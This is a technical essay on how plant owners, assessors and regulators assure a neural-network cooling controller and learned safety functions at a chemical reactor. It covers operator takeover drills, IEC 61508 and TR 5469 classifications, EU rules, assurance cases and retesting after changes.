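Many designs rely on an operator to take over when the automatic protections reach their limits. CISA and ASD's ACSC advise plants to set thresholds for returning to control without AI, but they warn that problems can escalate before operators notice an AI system's errors. When the reactor heats at 2 °C a minute, the automatic monitor has to act by 157 °C. If an operator needs three minutes to notice an alarm, understand it and open the valve, the alarm has to sound at about 151 °C. At 4 °C a minute, it would have to sound below the normal running temperature, so the operator could not respond in time.

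A three-minute response is realistic only if the operator believes the alarm. The agencies warn that false alarms increase operators' mental workload and can lead to further mistakes. They advise plants to compare the number of false alarms with the number of genuine ones. With 526 false alarms a year, the reactor's fallback monitor would interrupt the control room more than once a day. It should therefore log routine switches to the fallback and sound an alarm only for those that need a response.

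Automation can also erode the skills operators need to take over. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the ability to run equipment by hand and may miss critical information if the AI misses it too. At Yokkaichi, operators had adjusted the distillation column themselves for years before the learned controller was introduced, so they could take over with familiar methods. People hired since 2022 may have had far less practice. The agencies recommend maintaining operating skills and teaching staff to check AI outputs against other sensors and their own senses, but their guidance does not measure how quickly skills fade or how much training is needed to prevent it.

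A plant can use drills to measure how well its operators take over when the network fails. On a training simulator, an instructor makes the network fail without warning and records the time until the operator notices, the time until the valve opens, and the highest temperature reached. The drills should include a misleading sensor and a night shift, because an announced afternoon exercise is too easy. To claim with 95% confidence that operators fail in fewer than one takeover in ten, the plant needs 29 drills without a failure. With five crews and one drill per crew each quarter, that takes about a year and a half.

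The result of a takeover drill applies only to the type of failure practised, and a crew that has practised the same failure several times will respond faster than it would to a surprise. Regular shifts under manual or conventional control would give operators broader practice and test the idle fallback controller, but the plant would lose some of the efficiency it installed the network to gain. If drills show that operators cannot respond in time, the owner has to automate the takeover or slow the process, for example by reducing the feed rate.

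## What standards and regulators accept as evidence

People outside the project, such as an independent assessor, an insurer or a regulator, have to accept the evidence for the cooled reactor's network before it can take over the cooling valve. In Britain, enforcing authorities normally expect owners to demonstrate safety by following standards and recognised good practice, according to the IET's *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024). Where neither exists, an owner can argue from first principles. The IET finds no generally agreed norms for good safety practice with AI, so the owner of an ML component has to argue much of its safety this way.

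Process plants already have a procedure for independent review, the functional safety assessment, which Lundteigen describes in *Functional Safety and IEC 61508*. One assessment is mandatory before start-up, and others follow at regular intervals, for example every five years. One or two assessors typically prepare for a few days, then spend a day or two on site and check a sample of the main documents. When a component is a neural network, assessors cannot trace a requirement into its weights, so they depend more on a document that explains how the separate pieces of evidence fit together.

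### The 2010 edition of IEC 61508

The current edition of IEC 61508 dates from 2010. It grades techniques for each SIL, from mandatory or highly recommended down to "not recommended". Lundteigen explains that engineers may still use a "not recommended" technique but should justify the choice.

Engineers often cite one of these grades as a near-ban on AI. Analog Devices' *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, a chip maker's blog post, summarises it as AI not being recommended above SIL 1, with no recommendation either way at SIL 1. But the entry's full name, which the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) reproduces, is "Artificial intelligence – fault correction", and it appears in a table on software architecture, among techniques for detecting faults and recovering from them. Read literally, it covers AI that corrects faults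 in a system, not a network that performs the safety function itself. Analog Devices also quotes the standard's favourable description of the technique, which states that AI can support supervisory actions "in a very efficient way".

Lundteigen nevertheless concludes that the 2010 edition does not permit AI, for a different reason. The standard lists properties that safety software should have, including a correct specification, freedom from design faults, simplicity and predictable behaviour. A trained model does not easily meet any of these expectations, because its specification is implicit in its data. This is a better argument than the table entry, since a network inside a safety function would have to meet the expectations whatever the entry covers. The argument is less decisive for a small, frozen network, because its output is repeatable and engineers can prove some of its limits,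 although such a proof does not supply the missing specification.

Manufacturers add their own restrictions. Lundteigen gives the example of ABB's safety controllers, where safety functions may be programmed in a text-based language only if the program contains no loops. A neural network normally runs as a few short loops over its weights, so on these controllers engineers would have to write out each of the 2,750 multiplications in a network the size of the reactor's.

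These rules concern safety functions, so they would apply to the runaway detector but not directly to the cooling network.

### The third edition

IEC is close to replacing the 2010 edition of IEC 61508. The final vote on IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026), the third edition of Part 1, closed on 13 November 2026. IEC held an earlier vote on the software part from February to May 2025 and registered that part's final text in June 2026. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date. Until then the 2010 edition applies, and the drafts' wording may still change.

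The new edition's rules use the term "software technology classes" instead of "artificial intelligence". Broadly, class I covers AI that engineers can develop and review under existing functional safety standards. Class II needs additional methods, and class III has no known set of methods that would reduce the risk enough. The draft scope of Part 1, published by BSI, the British standards body, covers class I, but covers class II only in combination with ISO/IEC TS 22440.

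In the draft of Part 1, a note allows engineers to apply a SIL to the hardware that runs a class III algorithm, but the scope gives no route for the algorithm itself. In the version that BSI published, the draft of the software part applies to class I and then names classes II and III without stating whether they are included. If the final text follows Part 1, an owner who wants to use a class III model will have to keep it out of the safety function and protect the plant with conventional equipment.

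Class II depends on TS 22440, a three-part document that was still unfinished in the spring of 2026. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a project notice from the German standards body, describes Part 1 as requirements for use alongside functional safety standards. BSI's *Artificial intelligence* describes Part 2 as guidance, written by a joint group of AI and functional safety experts. Part 3 will contain examples. ISO/IEC reports that it registered Part 1 as a new project in May 2024 and that the comment period on a draft of Part 3 closed in April 2026. If the third edition appears before TS 22440 is complete, the runaway detector's owner will have a rule that refers to requirements nobody can apply yet.

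IEC also lists more detailed competence requirements and new requirements on the independence of those who carry out assurance work among the changes in the third edition. Both changes affect ML components, and a plant whose data scientists are the only people able to test its neural network may have trouble meeting both sets of requirements.

### Usage levels and technology classes

The classes come from ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report engineers usually call TR 5469. The Indian publication mentioned above adopts it unchanged. Technical reports contain guidance, not requirements, but Myklebust and colleagues expect certification bodies to ask for compliance with them. According to Ladkin's *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems* (2024), courts treat IEC documents as a guide to the profession's practice, whether or not their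 clauses are mandatory.

TR 5469 covers three uses of AI: inside a safety function, in equipment that a conventional safety function protects, and as a tool for developing safety functions. It divides these further into usage levels according to how the AI can affect safety.

| Use at the reactor | Usage level | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Runaway detector that stops the feed | A1 | The AI makes decisions inside a safety function |
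| Network that diagnoses faults in the trip's sensor | A2 | The AI is part of the safety system but does not decide when to trip |
| Language model that writes the trip's program | B1 | The AI works only during development, on a function that will act automatically |
| Cooling network | C | The AI is outside the safety function but affects how often it must act |
| Price forecast on an isolated office computer | D | The AI cannot affect the safety function |

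Level B2 is for AI used in developing functions that do not make automatic decisions.

The cooling network is entered at level C because the report's own example of that level is an AI technique that raises or lowers the demand rate on a safety system. The network does not qualify for level D, where many owners would place it because the trip is separate. Level D requires enough separation and control of the AI's behaviour that it has no effect on the safety function. In the earlier calculation for the reactor, a rise from 0.1 to one demand a year made accidents ten times as frequent with the same trip.

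The technology class then determines which methods the engineers can use. TR 5469 bases the class largely on whether people can understand and verify what the model has learned. A temperature formula with four fitted weights could be class I, because an engineer can check each weight against the physics. The reactor's network, with 2,851 learned numbers, is more likely to be class II. A large language model would very likely be class III. Parts of the same component can belong to different classes. For example, the library that multiplies the network's numbers is ordinary software and therefore class I.

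For class II, engineers fill the gaps in existing standards with further testing, analysis and protective design. No adequate set of methods exists for class III at levels A1 to C, but at level D ordinary risk-reduction methods are enough for every class.

The classification also restricts learning in service. At levels A1 to C, the example table allows only offline learning, completed during development. The controller that cooled two commercial buildings retrained itself every day, so a similar controller at the reactor would not fit the table. Its owner would have to freeze and assess each version before use.

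*Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety*, published by the German occupational safety commission KAN while the report was still a draft, objected that the classes depend on compliance with standards rather than on features of the technology. This objection is still partly valid, because if a future standard covers small neural networks, the reactor's network could move from class II to class I without changing. KAN also objected that the usage levels ignore the risk of the whole system. A runaway detector on a laboratory flask and one on a 20-tonne vessel would both be A1, so engineers still need a hazard analysis and a SIL to decide how much evidence is enough.

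### From hazards to acceptance criteria

For class II, TR 5469 divides an AI system into three stages: acquiring data, learning from it and producing outputs. At each stage, engineers choose the properties they need, then the methods that can demonstrate those properties, and finally the acceptance criteria. For the reactor's data, they might choose coverage of warm-water operation as the property, count independent periods of it as the method, and require at least 20 periods from three different summers.

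The report links the data to the hazard analysis through four questions. The reactor's engineers would check whether the data include every hazardous scenario, whether the test data cover the reasonable variations of each, whether there are enough sufficiently different examples, and whether the result stays stable when the input varies slightly. These questions expose gaps that an average error hides. If the hazard analysis lists overcooling during start-up and every record of it comes from one morning, the data include the scenario but lack its reasonable variations and enough sufficiently different examples.

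The report suggests including rare, high-impact events in the data in proportion to their risk rather than their actual frequency, so error rates need careful interpretation. Suppose a test set contains 100 runaways and 200 normal periods, and the detector's only errors are two missed runaways. Its estimated probability of failure on demand is 2%, which is the relevant figure for a SIL. Its error rate over the whole set is 0.7%, but this doesn't estimate its error rate in the plant, where runaways are far rarer. An assessor should therefore ask which population each percentage describes.

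An annex assesses whether each software technique in IEC 61508-3 suits AI. It finds most of them applicable, including functional tests, simulation and failure analysis, but it is written for class I elements. Structural coverage works for the underlying libraries and the code that describes the model, though the report says that it is less informative there and that the input space can be difficult to cover. The annex rates formal verification as hardly possible for a whole AI system. The 2026 verification competition showed that this judgement is out of date for small networks, so a team whose network has 2,851 weights has little reason to omit formal verification.

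### Ladkin's objection about feedback

Ladkin argues that TR 5469 describes the wrong kind of system for control. In the wording Ladkin quotes, an AI system combines a model, which holds knowledge, with an algorithm, which draws information from the model, for example to make a prediction. Ladkin compares the model to an oracle that answers questions, which suits a program that classifies medical scans.

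The quoted text suits a controller much less well. One of Ladkin's examples is a modified F-15 fighter that NASA flew in the early 2000s, in which a neural network helped the pilot keep control after the loss of some control surfaces. The network receives the state of the aircraft and sends commands to the actuators, rather than answering questions. The commands change the aircraft's motion, which the sensors report back to the network. An adaptive controller also has a direct safety role, because a wrong command can cause harm, whereas the quoted text compares the algorithm to a software library with no safety role of its own.

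The published report addresses part of this criticism. It now refers to a model and its parameters instead of an algorithm and a model, and it states that safety depends on both. The reactor's network fits that description, with its layers as the model and its 2,851 numbers as the parameters. Ladkin's claim that a prediction and an actuator command are irreconcilable outputs was also too strong because, as he acknowledges, the quoted text gives prediction only as an example.

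The objection about feedback still holds. The report's diagram runs in one direction, from data through learning to outputs, and, as a note under it states, it omits the feedback loops of AI systems that change the real-world situation. An owner who followed only the diagram could set a limit on the error of each valve setting and still approve a network like the faulty one in the shadow-mode example.

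Ladkin suggests that an adaptive controller should be accurate on every input in its operating envelope. That criterion works only if the team derives the permitted error from closed-loop behaviour. The reactor's acceptance criteria should therefore include a limit on the vessel's temperature over time, and the team should test or prove that the network, valve and plant model together stay within it.

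### Guidance for plant operators

The guidance that CISA and ASD's ACSC issued with partner agencies in December 2025 advises the people who run plants to test an AI system away from the production system first. For the reactor, that means using a simulator and a hardware-in-the-loop rig. The owner also has to choose the thresholds for returning to control without AI, which might include the switching temperature of 157 °C or three unexplained takeovers by the fallback controller in a month.

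The agencies' advice against letting language models make safety decisions agrees with how TR 5469 treats class III. Alhazmi's best configurations avoided every trip in 39 simulated episodes, but that shows only that the failure rate is below about 7% per episode at 95% confidence, which is far from what SIL 2 requires of a safety function. The advice is therefore sound for safety functions, but it should not stop plants from testing language models in advisory roles.

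NIST's work is at an earlier stage. Sheh and Stanley's concept note of April 2026 shows assessors where American guidance is heading, but it contains no pass/fail criteria for a network.

### Binding rules

The European Union has written some of these ideas into law. Its Machinery Regulation of 2023, which applies from 20 January 2027, covers safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to ensure safety functions. The manufacturer must involve an independent body in certifying such a component. This rule could cover a learned device that stops a centrifuge when a person approaches, but not a network that only adjusts the centrifuge's speed for quality, because that network does not ensure a safety function. The wording is unclear on whether the rule covers a network that learned during development and was then frozen, so a manufacturer should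 settle the question with the independent body before designing the tests.

The EU's AI Act treats some uses of AI in critical infrastructure as high-risk. The list quoted by Myklebust and colleagues includes safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, so a trained model that monitors water pressure to protect a supply network could qualify. The chemical reactor is not on this list, but its safety devices could still come under the Act through EU product laws, such as the one on pressure equipment. The duties of providers of high-risk systems include risk management, data quality, record-keeping, human oversight and monitoring after installation.

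These duties were originally due to apply from August 2026 for the listed uses and August 2027 for products. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest, which led to the 2026 amendments. Older compliance guides still give the original dates, so owners should use the dates in the amended Act.

In the EU, a manufacturer can use a harmonised standard to demonstrate compliance with the corresponding law. Myklebust and colleagues sketch a path from TR 5469 to TS 22440, then to a European standard and finally to a harmonised one. Several steps remain, so for now a manufacturer of a learned safety component has to demonstrate more of its compliance itself.

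Nuclear regulators have so far relied on their existing rules. In 2024 the Canadian, British and American regulators published a joint paper on developing AI systems for nuclear applications, which offers shared principles but creates no new requirements. An operator who wants to use a trained model must still show, under the existing licence and rules, that the whole plant is safe.

### An assurance case for the reactor

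An owner who follows these documents ends up with many separate pieces of evidence. An assurance case joins them in a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Myklebust and colleagues compare it to arguing in a court of law and recommend it for AI because existing standards do not cover enough. The IET proposes ten "pillars" for such a case, from hazard analysis and data to human factors and maintenance, and stresses that the case must address how they interact.

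Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS), a method from the University of York, divides the argument into six stages. These suit a process controller just as well as an autonomous system. The main claim for the reactor is that there will be no more than 0.2 demands a year on the trip while the network controls the cooling. That figure comes from the owner's accident target and the reliability of the trip and relief valve.

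| Stage | Claim | Main evidence | What could defeat the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | At 0.2 demands a year, the plant meets its accident target | Hazard analysis and demand calculation | A hazard that the trip does not cover, such as overcooling |
| Requirements | A network that obeys its written limits keeps the vessel below the trip temperature | Closed-loop proof and simulation | A wrong plant model |
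| Data | The records cover every planned combination of conditions | Number of independent periods in each combination | Simulated records with faulty physics |
| Training | The team did not choose the final version by luck | Log of all versions and a locked test set | Repeated use of the same test set |
| Verification | The network obeys its limits | Proof and 500 temperature histories | Conditions outside the tested range |
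| Deployment | The installed network matches the tested one, and the fallback controller takes over in time | Output comparison, timing measurements and injected faults | A sensor shared by the network and its monitor |

The objections in the last column are the most valuable part. Specialists call them defeaters, and Myklebust and colleagues list defeaters among the topics that AI makes newly challenging. The people who wrote the case usually hope it succeeds, so someone else should search for defeaters.

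Suppose the proof covers cooling-water temperatures only up to 24 °C, the hottest reading in the plant's five years of records. The training data stop at the same temperature. The 500 test histories come from the same five years, and the team checked the simulator against those years too. The proof, the tests, the data and the simulation are not independent evidence, because they all depend on the river staying at or below 24 °C.

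Five summers are weak evidence for that. At 95% confidence, they show only that the chance of a hotter summer is below 45% a year. If each hotter summer caused one demand on the trip, the network could cause up to 0.45 demands a year from this source alone, more than twice the whole allowance. The four results would not reveal this problem, because each is correct within its limits.

The team could look for longer records from a river gauge. Fourteen summers below 24 °C would lower the limit to about 20% a year, but that would still use up the entire allowance, and old summers are a poor guide in a warming climate. Extending the data, simulation and proof to 28 °C would be better. The team could also have a monitor switch control to the fallback controller at 23 °C, if tests show that the fallback can hold the vessel with water at 28 °C. If even a fully open valve cannot supply enough cooling,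 no controller will solve the problem and the plant must reduce its feed rate on hot days.

### What to retest after a change

Engineers can use the same argument to work out which evidence a change affects. They find the claims that depend on the altered item, reopen those claims and everything that rests on them, and keep the rest. TR 5469 recommends planning for this during development. The owner would write a change protocol that lists foreseeable triggers, such as a drift alarm or a planned update, and the tests each one requires.

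| Change | Evidence to reopen | Tests to repeat | Evidence that normally stands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Data, training, verification and operating record | Proofs, all 500 histories, closed-loop simulation, checks of the installed copy and shadow mode | Hazard analysis and written limits |
| New PLC or conversion of the same network | Deployment | Output comparison, slowest response and takeover by the fallback controller | Data and training records |
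| New temperature sensor | Limits on sensor error and delay | Calibration, signal scaling and any proof that assumed a smaller error or delay | Training log |
| New feedstock | Hazard analysis, plant model, data coverage and switching temperature | Heat measurements, closed-loop proof, simulation, fallback and trip tests | Proofs about the network alone and timing measurements |
| Retuned fallback controller | Recoverable states and switching temperature | Takeover from the worst permitted states | Evidence about the network alone |

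Retraining requires the team to recheck more evidence about the network than any other change, because the team cannot confine its effects. TR 5469 warns that examples added to deal with one hazard can affect the protection against others. If the team retrains the network with fifty new records of warm-water operation, it must therefore repeat all the winter tests. Much of this work can run overnight, which is a good reason to keep the proofs and simulations in a form that a computer can repeat without help.

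Replacing a sensor can be a serious change even when it looks minor. TR 5469 gives the example of a replacement with a different bias voltage, which shifts the readings away from those in the training data. If the new sensor reads 2 °C low, the network will behave as if the vessel were 2 °C cooler. Lundteigen points out that fitting a transmitter with a different measuring range may also require engineers to revise the hazard and risk assessment.

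A new feedstock changes the plant but not the network's weights or outputs, so a team that retests only the network will find nothing wrong. But a more reactive feedstock can make the same correction unstable, as in the simplified reactor. The trip also needs checking, because a faster reaction leaves less time between reaching the trip temperature and the point when stopping the feed no longer helps.

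The operating record causes the most difficulty for owners who retrain often. The claim of 0.2 demands a year requires 15 reactor-years without a demand. If a site with three identical reactors retrains the network every year, the reactors collect only three reactor-years of data on each version. The site could run for decades without having enough evidence for the version in use. Manufacturers of conventional devices have a similar problem. Lundteigen cites the certification company Exida, which suggests 30 million operating hours across at least ten applications before a manufacturer relies on field experience. A thousand devices would take 3.4 years to collect those hours, and a software or hardware upgrade in the meantime can invalidate the data.

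A new version should inherit the bad test results of the previous one, even though good results do not carry over. If last year's version caused a demand on the trip, the cautious assumption is that the new version has the same weakness until the team has found the cause and tested the repair. An owner can ease the problem by retraining only when a drift monitor or a real change in the plant justifies it, and by relying more on proof and closed-loop simulation, which the team can repeat for each version in days. Meanwhile, the fallback controller can run the reactor. It uses some extra energy, but the evidence for it is still valid.
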